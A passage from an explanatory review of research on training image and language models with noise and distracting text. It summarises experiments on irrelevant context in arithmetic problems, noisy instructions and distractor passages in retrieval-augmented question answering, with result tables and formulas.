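Training on one well-chosen noise level worked better than training on a mixture of levels, and it barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Rusak and colleagues concluded that mixing levels was unnecessary and even harmful for these corruptions. But every level in the mixture was weaker than 0.5, so the single level may have worked better partly because it was stronger. Their gains were larger than those Ford and colleagues had reported, perhaps because they tuned the noise level, kept half of each batch clean and started from a trained network.

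To make the learned noise, Rusak and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, to produce the noise that most degraded the classifier's performance. The generator had to treat every pixel independently and keep the total length of the noise fixed. They trained the two networks in turn, and included noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier would still handle it well. They also regularly restarted the generator from scratch to find new weaknesses in the classifier.

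This worked very well against noise of the same kind. A newly trained generator needed noise of length 95 to fool the resulting classifier, compared with 32 for the one trained on Gaussian noise and 16 for the original. But the learned noise raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on other corruptions and 0.5 under attack. The generator did not take the image as input, so it could learn which noise was harmful in general but could not find the worst change to a particular photograph. Adversarial training searches for that change, and the classifier it produced was about twice as accurate under attack but much less accurate everywhere else.

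### When noise of one kind does not help with another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, after training networks from scratch to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white) did no better than chance on uniform noise (each pixel shifted by a random amount), even though the two look much alike to a person.

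Training on more kinds of distortion did little to prepare a network for a new kind. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on eight distortions at once, and it handled all eight well. On a kind of noise left out of its training, it got only 11% to 14% right, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used much heavier noise. Their salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels, and they reduced the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. When so little of the picture is left, a network may learn to recognize it in a way that works only for one kind of noise. The two tests also set different standards. Rusak and colleagues counted a gain of about five percentage points as a success, even though their network still got more than half of the blurred, snowy and otherwise corrupted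 images wrong. Together, the results suggest that well-tuned noise helps somewhat with other disturbances, but a model that must resist a particular kind usually has to be trained on it.

### Why more noise eventually hurts

Noise can stop helping before it prevents learning, because a model can become too good at ignoring changes. *Training Image Derivatives* (Avrutskiy, 2023) measured this with networks that located the corners of a cube in a small image. Such a network can fail by changing its answer when a meaningless change is made to the image, or by keeping its answer when the cube has moved. As the training noise rose from σ = 0.005 to 0.17, the networks kept getting less prone to the first failure. From about 0.1, they became more prone to the second and more vulnerable overall. The network trained at 0.095 was the most robust, but accuracy on clean images fell steadily across the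 whole range of noise.

A language model could fail in the second way if it learned to dismiss any document that disagreed with the rest. It would then resist the false total for *Titanic* but also ignore a correct new one.

Noise also can't make up for a poor simulation of the features that matter to the task. In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) trained networks to locate simple objects in real images, using simulated images of eight levels of quality. All the training sets had randomized colors and camera positions. The average sideways error was 4.37 cm with the crudest images, 1.44 cm once they included directional lighting, and 0.53 cm with the best images. Realism improved accuracy even though Tobin and colleagues had shown that unrealistic images could be good enough for a robot to pick things up. Random textures and distractor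 objects also mattered when the background was unknown and cluttered.

In these experiments, extra noise helped most when the model could still learn the task, the right answer stayed the same, and the noise disturbed features that should not affect the answer. This pattern doesn't predict the best amount of noise. A value such as σ = 0.5 is specific to one network and one set of images, and what a model can learn depends on its memory, its training time and whether the noise grows gradually.

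### A similar experiment for language models

To find the best amount of noise for a language model, a developer would have to vary the number of distractors separately from their difficulty. Suppose users' questions typically contain two distractors. The developer could train models with zero, one, two, four or eight distractors per question, using random, hard and adversarial distractors in separate conditions for each number above zero. That makes 13 training conditions, or 65 models with five runs of each. Some arithmetic tests already grade distractors as light, medium or hard, which would help to define the difficulty levels.

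Everything else should stay the same, including the starting model, the questions, the evidence, the number of training examples and the share of examples without distractors. Length needs particular care because eight documents make a longer input than two, and a model might improve from practice on long inputs rather than from learning to ignore distractors. The developer could avoid this by making the distractors shorter as their number grows. The evidence should also appear in random positions so that the model can't learn to find it by position.

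Training time is harder to hold fixed. If every model gets the same number of steps, those trained on the hardest distractors may look worse only because they learn more slowly. If every model trains until it stops improving, those same models will use more computing power, as the best robot-hand policies did. Reporting both comparisons would show how much of any gain came from the noise itself.

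All the models should then be tested under the same conditions: no distractors, the expected two, many more than eight, and kinds that none of the models saw in training. Some questions should include a new document that correctly changes the answer, to catch models that have learned to ignore too much. A separate test should let an attacker revise the distractor text against each trained model, because the amount of training noise that works best against ordinary distractors may not work best against an attack.

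## Irrelevant text in reasoning problems

Arithmetic word problems allow something close to the experiment just described, because a program can generate thousands of them and add any number of irrelevant facts without changing the answers. Researchers have used these problems to test whether a model learns to ignore distractors when it trains on more distractors, more misleading ones or a wider variety.

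### From one sentence to a full input

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced an early test, GSM-IC, in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell sharply. It fell less when they told the model to ignore irrelevant information, or when they sampled several solutions and took the most common answer.

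Some later models were much less affected by irrelevant text. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) gave ten models sets of 56 school problems and filled up to 90% of the input with encyclopedia pages, news articles and financial statements. GPT-4o, released in 2024, solved 35 fewer problems with the extra text. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model from the same year that reasoned at length before answering, solved only two fewer. The experiment did not train any model on distractors, so it doesn't show whether such training would have helped GPT-4o.

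### A problem about supermarkets

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, did train on distractors. Their test, GSM-DC, builds each problem like this:

1. Draw a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow means that one quantity depends on another. The arrows never form a loop.
2. Pick a quantity to ask about, and find the path of quantities that a solver needs to calculate it.
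3. Turn unused quantities into distractors. Arrows can lead from the path to a distractor but never back, so the answer can't depend on a distractor.
4. Write each quantity as a sentence from a template, shuffle the sentences and put the question at the end.

In one of the smallest problems, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. How many Zion Markets does Science Park have? The answer is 3 + 1 = 4. All arithmetic is modulo 5, so the numbers restart at 0 after 4, which keeps the sums small.

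The "light" version of this problem adds one irrelevant statement, that Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets. The "medium" version adds three and the "hard" version fourteen. One of the fourteen is that Arts Campus has two more Seafood City Supermarkets than Science Park has Zion Markets. A solver doesn't need this statement, even though it mentions the quantity in the question.

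A program then checks every line of the model's solution. Step accuracy requires both the right path and correct arithmetic throughout. If the model writes 3 + 1 = 0, it passes on path accuracy because it used the right quantities, but fails on step accuracy because the arithmetic is wrong. If it unnecessarily works out the number of Seafood City Supermarkets before answering 4, its final answer is right, but it fails on path accuracy because it followed a distractor. This strictness is useful because a model that guessed among the five possible answers would be right about one time in five.

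Yang and colleagues first tested existing models without further training. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. They report that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors, and that Grok-3-Beta's exponent rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. With an exponent of 0.49, going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 3.8, but Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose only from 57% to 81%. The exact power law is doubtful, though distractors may still do more harm on longer problems.

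### Training on more distractors than the test contains

For the training experiment, Yang and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion parameters. Each version of it learned from 30,000 problems of 2 to 15 steps, going through them 50 times. Training updated all of the model's parameters, which had worked better in an earlier comparison than LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added ones. These are the step accuracies:

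| Training problems | 2–15 steps, with distractors | 2–15 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.91% | 81.95% | 13.19% | 17.05% |
| Light | 64.79% | 67.33% | 6.90% | 7.09% |
| Medium | 65.79% | 69.39% | 7.23% | 9.95% |
| Hard | 77.95% | 82.30% | 18.57% | 19.86% |
| Mixed | 73.23% | 78.09% | 15.33% | 15.62% |

The hard training set gave the best result in every column, even on problems with few distractors. On light test problems of up to 15 steps, the model trained on the hard set scored 78.36% and the one trained on the light set scored 67.21%. This is the closest thing to a direct test of exaggerated noise in language models, because the hard set had more distractors than the test, and training on it worked better than matching the test. With 1,400 test problems, the 11-point gap is far too large to come from the choice of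 problems. Chance in training could still account for some of it, because Yang and colleagues give one figure for each condition and no spread between runs.

Distractors also caused arithmetic errors. On problems with distractors and up to 15 steps, the model trained on clean data found the right path 41.3% of the time, but miscalculated in about one in eight of those solutions. The model trained on mixed data found the right path 74.7% of the time and miscalculated in one in fifty of those solutions.

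Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety. But they set the difficulty levels by the number of distractors, not by how misleading each one is, so the "hard" set is just the one with the most distractors. The mixed set combines the three levels, so it has fewer distractors on average than the hard set and no new kinds. All the distractors concern the same places and shops as the useful facts. *DAGGER* (2026), which adds similar distractors to Bengali problems, points out that surface cues can't filter them out, though they might filter out sentences appended at random. GSM-DC is therefore good evidence about the number of distractors, but provides little evidence about their difficulty or variety.

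Light training cut accuracy on clean problems from 81.95% to 67.33%, while hard training left it unchanged. This is odd because the light training set is close to the clean one. Its problems have at most two distractors, and none from 11 steps upward, because longer problems leave fewer spare quantities to use as distractors. Perhaps a few distractors disrupt the model's habit of using every number in a problem but are too few to teach it a reliable alternative. The drop could also be a chance result of a single training run, in which case the advantage of hard over light training would be smaller than it looks.

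None of the models did well on problems longer than those in training. In a separate comparison of clean training with the mixed set, the benefit of distractors had mostly disappeared by 19 steps. Yang and colleagues improved the results by adding a second model that scored partial solutions, so the system could drop bad ones and continue the best. On the longer problems with distractors, this raised the hard-trained model's accuracy from 18.57% to 24.17%.

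The longer problems were also the experiment's only test of transfer. They use the same templates and the same kinds of distractors, so success on them would not show that the model could ignore the *Interstellar* sentence in a question about *Titanic*. No one wrote distractors specifically to make the trained model fail, either.

### Eleven tests and much longer distractors

Lee and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, takes 2,766 questions from eleven existing tests that cover reasoning, questions about documents, tool use and alignment (including social bias). Each model answers the questions with no added text, with random documents, with a random chat history and with a hard distractor. The tests with questions about documents already had hard distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard distractors for the other tests, and Lee and colleagues discarded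 any that changed the answer or gave it away. Except in one mathematics test, most distractors are more than 12,000 tokens long.

The table gives each model's average score over the eleven tests:

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
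| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Hard distractors did the most damage to every model's average. The size of the drops depends partly on the kind of average, though. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

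which a single score near zero can drag down. The last model's fall from 32.4 to 6.3 is the source of the paper's headline figure of an 80% drop. Much of it comes from one customer-service test, where the score went from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary mean of the same eleven scores fell by about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

The paper also overstates the effect of random text on social bias. It says random distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the bias test from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0% to 33.7%, but the lower scores are in the rows for hard distractors. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0% and 87.0%. Random text did cause large drops on some other alignment questions. For example, random documents cut gpt-oss-120b's score from 84.7% to 49.5% on a test for signs of a survival instinct.

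On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, hard distractors did not consistently lower scores more than random documents did. Three of the seven models scored higher with hard distractors, including gpt-oss-120b (90.0% against 86.7%), and three scored lower by less than five points. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse, scoring 41.4% with hard distractors and 69.8% with random documents. The distractors for this test were noticeably shorter, which may be why the hard ones did little extra harm to most models. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues combined different kinds of distractors while keeping their total length fixed, and combining all three kinds did the most harm. Variety therefore makes the test harder, but this doesn't show that variety in training makes a model more robust.

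### Imitation and reward

Lee and colleagues trained three of the models on NoisyInstruct in different ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce a given answer and the passage that supported it. Reinforcement learning instead had the model attempt each question three times and gave each attempt a reward *R*. The method, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

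$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If one of three attempts is right and earns a reward of 1, its *A* is about 1.41, and the *A* of each wrong attempt is about −0.71.

A reward for right answers alone can't show whether the model used the evidence. A model that remembered the total for *Titanic* would earn the full reward without finding the right page. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second reward, which they call RARE. The model marks the passage that it considers useful, and a judge model rewards it if the passage matches the correct source. These are the average scores:

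| Model | Distractor | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reward for answer | Reward for answer and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| | Random chat | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| | Hard | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| | Random chat | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
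| | Hard | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| | Random chat | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| | Hard | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The paper gives 55.5 for the first row, but the harmonic mean of that row's eleven scores is about 44.7. The gain from training is therefore about 25%, not the 55% in the paper.

Rewarding the source as well as the answer gave the best harmonic mean in all nine rows, though the largest model gained only one to three points over no training. Fine-tuning lowered the harmonic mean in eight rows. One of those drops is misleading. With random documents, the 8B model's harmonic mean fell because its score on the customer-service test went from 1.7 to 1.1, but its ordinary mean rose from 36.2 to 41.3. For the two Qwen models, fine-tuning caused large losses on most of the tests.

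Qwen3-4B's low starting score is another reason for caution. With random documents, the untrained model scored 45.2 in the benchmark results but only 35.7 in this experiment, possibly because the settings differed. Training with both rewards raised the score to 44.7, slightly below the benchmark result. The comparison between training methods could still be fair, but the gains may partly reflect the low starting score.

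The experiment also can't show how much the distractors contributed, because every trained model learned from NoisyInstruct and none was trained with the same rewards and questions but without distractors. The noise wasn't exaggerated in length either. The longest inputs were 8,192 tokens in fine-tuning and 4,096 in reinforcement learning, while most of the test distractors were over 12,000 tokens.

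### Distractors that a model writes against itself

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, made the difficulty of the distractors part of the training. A single model plays two roles. It first solves a mathematics problem several times without help. It then writes misleading hints for the same problem, and tries to solve it again with each hint in the input. The reward for a hint *h* on a problem *q* is the drop in the success rate:

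$$R(q,h) = p(q) - p(q,h)$$

If the model solves a problem in seven of eight clean attempts but only two of eight with the hint, the hint's reward is 0.625. If the model solves the problem only once in eight clean attempts, the reward for any hint is at most 0.125. The reward therefore favors hints that make the model fail problems it can otherwise solve.

This is a form of adversarial training that also keeps the clean problems in the training data. It raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks by 10.2, 9.1 and 7.2 points for models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues ran comparisons to rule out extra computing time or a fixed set of training examples as the cause, and they credit the continual search for new weaknesses. Hints from the 4B model also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by about 4 to 5 points, so other models share weaknesses it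 found. As with any such search, the training covers only the kinds of hint the model can generate.

### When irrelevant text shortens reasoning

Distractors can also lower accuracy without misleading the model about any fact. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed long extracts from Shakespeare's plays before Olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%, and the average length of its reasoning fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. The researchers also read the reasoning of another model, which briefly dismissed the plays as irrelevant and showed no sign of confusion.

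The model checked its work less when the input contained irrelevant text. Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished solutions and had the model write them again. With no irrelevant text in the input, the model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens, it did so 46% of the time and wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often.

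Lee and colleagues found the opposite effect on reasoning length. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens their models spent on reasoning and the less accurate they became. The two findings are compatible if a model processes a distractor that resembles the question as possible evidence but immediately ignores a Shakespeare play. In that case, training a model to reject hard distractors would not necessarily restore the checks that random text suppresses.

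Rodionov and colleagues tried to restore them by fine-tuning. They took a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, and a tenth of the dataset made for its earlier training. They left about a quarter of the examples unchanged and put up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or unrelated chat before the rest. The table gives accuracy on 500 mathematics problems and the average number of reasoning tokens, before and after fine-tuning:

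| Irrelevant text in the input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 96.1% | 2,671 | 2,869 |
| 16,000 tokens of chat | 92.2% | 94.5% | 1,781 | 2,674 |
| 32,000 tokens of chat | 89.1% | 89.8% | 1,611 | 2,606 |
| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 91.4% | 93.8% | 1,908 | 2,806 |

Fine-tuning restored the reasoning to almost its usual length, even with twice as much irrelevant text as in training. Accuracy on problems with irrelevant text rose, but so did accuracy on clean problems. The longer reasoning did not reduce the accuracy lost when 32,000 tokens of chat were added, which was 5.4 points before training and 6.3 points after.

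Removing the irrelevant text helped more than asking the model to recheck its work. Rodionov and colleagues took solutions that Gemma 4 31B had written with the plays in its input and added a prompt to check everything again. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the input, and to 71.8% with the plays removed.

### Damaged instructions

Noise can also affect the instruction itself. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on 122,806 examples. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions, varying the share of instructions altered from none to all.

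The benefits were small and uneven. On a broad knowledge test in which every instruction was damaged, Llama 70B scored 72.8% after training on only damaged instructions and 71.4% after training on clean ones. On a reasoning test with damaged instructions, Qwen 72B scored 70.8% after either kind of training. Qwen 7B scored 54.9% on the same test before any fine-tuning, 50.6% after clean training, and 54.8% after training with half of the instructions damaged, so the damaged instructions prevented a loss but did not improve on the original model.

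Alajrami and colleagues also varied the noise by shuffling between 25% and 100% of the words in every training instruction. On school arithmetic problems with intact instructions, a Llama 8B model scored 56.0% when trained with no shuffling, 60.5% with half the words shuffled and 58.0% with all of them shuffled. Each figure varied by about two points between runs, so there is no clear best level. Complete shuffling did no evident harm, probably because the rest of each training example still showed the task.

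Repairing a damaged instruction may work better than training a model to tolerate the damage. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) searched for misspellings and word replacements that lowered accuracy on three classification tasks. A model fine-tuned to restore the instructions reduced the drop in accuracy by 59.2% on average. Asking an ordinary model to repair them, several times if necessary, reduced it by 44.3%, and training the model to represent damaged and clean instructions similarly reduced it by 33.8%. Repair works because a misspelled instruction has an original to restore, but a distractor can be well written, so there may be nothing to repair.

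### Why the results differ

Fine-tuning on distractors more than doubled accuracy in GSM-DC and usually lowered it in NoisyBench. One likely reason is that every GSM-DC problem can be solved the same way, by starting from the question and tracing back through the quantities it depends on. The model was trained to do this on the same sentence patterns that appeared in the test. No such procedure works for all eleven tests in NoisyBench.

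The models also differed in how much ability they had to lose. Lee and colleagues started with models that already reasoned well, and they attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities. The small model in GSM-DC may have forgotten a great deal too, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on GSM-DC problems, which wouldn't reveal that. Forgetting is not inevitable, since Rodionov and colleagues' model improved on clean problems after fine-tuning. The source of the training examples may matter more than the noise. Rodionov and colleagues took theirs from a dataset made for their model's earlier training, while NoisyInstruct came from a collection made for a different family of models.

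The reasoning demonstrated in the training examples also matters. Every example solution in GSM-DC uses only the relevant quantities, so a model that imitates it practices selection at each step. Rodionov and colleagues' examples demonstrated thorough reasoning, but their model learned to copy the length more easily than the substance. Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning examples also identified the right source, however, so good demonstrations alone are evidently not enough.

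Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems because the model learns from its own attempts, but it limits how far a developer can exaggerate the noise. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. With three attempts, a reward only for right answers and a probability *p* of success on each attempt, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

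This is 75% when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 14% when it succeeds one time in twenty. The model therefore learns as little from distractors that almost always make it fail as from those it almost always ignores. The most useful difficulty rises as the model improves, which is a reason to adjust the distractors during training rather than use a fixed set of very hard ones.

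## Retrieved documents

A model can't answer a GSM-DC problem about invented supermarkets from memory, so it has to find the relevant facts in the text. But it may have memorized what *Titanic* earned, and could then answer correctly while ignoring every document it receives. Training with bad documents could therefore teach a model to pick out good evidence, or just to rely less on documents in general. Ordinary accuracy scores often don't show which it learned.

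### Early training on good and bad passages

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, found that giving Llama 2 13B a random passage lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points on average across five sets of questions. Even the top Google result lowered accuracy on two of the sets. They then read some of the failures on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The model's wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked search result, but only 37% of the time when it was random. Random text therefore often caused wrong answers that it did not contain.

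The RetRobust training method pairs each question with a single passage, which is equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question. Training used 1,000 examples for simple questions and about 1,500 for each of two sets of multi-step questions.

When tested with random passages, RetRobust scored 3.2 points higher on average than a model trained only on top results. The gain was only 0.2 points with top-ranked passages and 0.4 points with low-ranked ones, so the extra noise in training helped mainly against random passages, the easiest kind to recognize. With random passages, RetRobust did about as well as a model trained and tested without any documents, which is the best result to expect when the documents are useless.

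*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) trained models for use with a collection of documents known in advance, such as a company's files. Most training examples included the correct document and four distractors, and the rest had only distractors. The example answers explained their reasoning and quoted the evidence. The table compares Llama 2 7B trained with RAFT to the same model fine-tuned on questions and answers alone. In the last three tests, the model must write working code based on the documentation of software libraries.

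| Test | Ordinary, no documents in test | Ordinary, documents in test | RAFT without reasoning | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 59.7 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA | 6.4 | 4.4 | 25.6 | 35.3 |
| Hugging Face | 61.1 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub | 84.9 | 82.8 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 86.6 | 60.3 | 83.2 | 86.9 |

Documents lowered the ordinary model's score on four of the five tests, probably because it hadn't been trained to use them. RAFT fixed this, but on the last two tests it scored almost the same as the ordinary model did without documents, so its high scores there don't show that it was using them. Much of its advantage on the first three tests came from the written reasoning.

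Zhang, Patil and colleagues also varied the number of documents in training, but gave the model three in each test. Training with four documents (including the correct one) worked best on Natural Questions, three on TriviaQA and two on HotpotQA. Training with only the correct document often did worse, but training with more documents than the test contained had no general advantage. The best share of training examples with the correct document also varied, from 40% to 100%.

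Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, reported that adding random documents to the input could improve a model's answers. They added these documents when the models were answering questions, not during training, so the result is not evidence for training on noise. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) found that the benefit disappeared for several modern models and was much smaller for Llama 3, and attributed most of the original gains to the settings used to run the models.

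### How many training examples should mislead

In *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024) tested models separately with correct and distracting documents. They fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 examples per task, replacing the correct document with a distracting one in 0%, 20% or 50% of the examples. They chose hard distractors from the top ten search results. The table gives results for Vicuna 33B, the largest model they trained. Each pair shows the score with a correct document, then the score with a distracting one. The score is the share of words in the right answer that appear in the model's answer.

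| Questions | Before training | No distractors | 20% distractors | 50% distractors | Trained and tested without documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 74.8 / 53.3 | 75.1 / 20.2 | 74.1 / 51.3 | 74.6 / 53.1 | 53.9 |
| Products | 63.3 / 45.6 | 81.0 / 44.4 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 82.5 / 53.3 | 53.5 |
| Several steps | 43.7 / 12.8 | 55.7 / 4.6 | 57.3 / 10.7 | 51.4 / 15.3 | 22.8 |
| Science | 64.8 / 54.1 | 82.0 / 38.0 | 82.1 / 58.4 | 80.3 / 61.9 | 64.3 |
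| Conversation | 50.2 / 29.0 | 71.4 / 24.8 | 68.3 / 41.9 | 68.1 / 44.6 | 48.6 |

Fine-tuning on correct documents alone taught the model to rely on any document it was given. On general knowledge, its score with a distracting document fell from 53.3 to 20.2. Using distracting documents in half of the training examples brought the score back to 53.1, so on this task the distractors only reversed the loss caused by fine-tuning. On the other four tasks, the model trained on this mix scored higher than it had before fine-tuning, with both correct and distracting documents.

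Shen and colleagues conclude that distractors in training do not reduce a model's ability to use correct documents. For this model, training with 50% distractors instead of only correct documents raised the average score by 19.2 points when the test document was distracting and lowered it by 1.7 points when the document was correct. If both figures are right, the training raises the overall average when more than about 8% of questions come with only a distracting document. But each task had just 200 test questions, too few to rule out a loss of several points on any one task.

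### Measuring how distracting a passage is

A developer who wants harder distractors needs a way to find them. *The Distracting Effect*, by Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, gives one. They show a model a question *q* and an irrelevant passage *p*, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

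$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

The model only has to process the prompt once, without writing an answer, so the measure is quick to compute. The most distracting passages were mostly the same across different models.

When Amiraz and colleagues improved their search by adding a second model to re-rank the results, the irrelevant passages that reached the top were more distracting than before. They also had a model write distractors, including passages that mention a wrong answer and deny it. One of these calls it a popular misconception that Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer, even though another passage in the input linked the song to the correct film, *Honeysuckle Rose*.

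Passages with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points when they appeared beside a correct passage. Even Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. Passages with an effect below 0.2 lowered its accuracy by only one point.

For training, Amiraz and colleagues used 800 questions with five passages each. In half of the examples, a correct passage appeared with the four most distracting passages they could find. The other half had the five most distracting passages and no correct one. They compared this with training on the top five re-ranked search results. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, first on questions with a correct passage in the input and then on questions without one:

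| Questions | No training | Top search results | Most distracting passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.7 / 12.8 | 63.2 / 19.9 | 59.8 / 32.0 |
| PopQA | 61.3 / 8.7 | 75.1 / 18.0 | 71.2 / 21.6 |
| TriviaQA | 86.4 / 39.8 | 87.5 / 58.4 | 87.0 / 68.9 |
| WebQA | 53.8 / 19.0 | 59.6 / 30.4 | 59.7 / 36.8 |

Harder distractors improved scores on every set when there was no correct passage, but on two of the sets they lowered scores by three to four points when there was one. With a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, they improved scores on three of the four sets when there was a correct passage, so the drop isn't inevitable.

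The large gains came on questions where the model had to answer from memory, so they show that it was less easily misled, but not that it had become better at finding evidence. Half of the hard training examples also had no correct passage, and the share in the search results may have been different, so some of the effect could come from practice at answering without evidence rather than from the difficulty of the passages.

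### A possible limit in attention

Fine-tuning may also be a poor way to teach a model to ignore text. Liu, Lin and Liu (2026) argue this in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* with an example: "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" The word "exhausted" is relevant only because it describes Bob and the question asks how Bob feels. Judging its relevance requires at least three pieces of information, but attention compares tokens in pairs. They prove that a single layer of limited size can't solve a simplified version of this problem for long inputs, but they rely on a conjecture for models with many layers.

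Large models probably have enough layers to judge relevance, so the argument about fine-tuning matters more here. Fine-tuning adds an adjustment to the score that attention gives each token. Because attention converts scores into shares with an exponential function, cutting an irrelevant token's weight to a hundredth, relative to the useful tokens, takes an adjustment about 4.6 lower than theirs. The adjustments to the useful tokens, however, must be nearly equal, or they will change how the model weighs one piece of evidence against another. If ε is the largest acceptable relative change in the useful tokens' shares, the adjustments to them can differ by at most about

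$$\xi_r \lesssim \ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For a 5% change, this is about 0.05. A single linear adjustment must therefore separate useful tokens from noise by a wide margin while treating all useful tokens almost alike.

The remedy is to pass each adjustment *x* through a curve before adding it to the score:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} \max(\xi\tanh x,\; x) & x \ge 0 \\ \min(\xi\tanh x,\; x) & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

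With ξ = 5, adjustments of 2 and −2 become about 4.8 and −4.8, so the gap between useful and useless tokens more than doubles. Adjustments of 2 and 3 become 4.8 and 5.0, so the gap between two useful tokens shrinks. Above about 5, the curve becomes a straight line, so the model can still favor some tokens strongly.

Liu and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions, giving each model the correct documents and three irrelevant ones from a search. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.2 before training, 72.0 after ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, and 74.2 with the curve added. When the model got only the top five search results, which might not include a correct document, the averages were 24.7, 40.7 and 42.9. Adding the curve helped consistently, but ordinary fine-tuning provided about nine tenths of the improvement. The limit they describe is therefore not much of an obstacle in practice, perhaps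 partly because a model doesn't have to keep its original pattern of attention to answer correctly.

Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning the task itself, because Liu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on correct documents alone. They also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions from 56.3% to 61.2% without any training, by moving the question to the front. These models process text in order, so the question can't affect how they process a document that comes before it. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) proposes finding the neurons that respond to relevant and irrelevant text and fine-tuning only those.

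### Ignoring a document that is right

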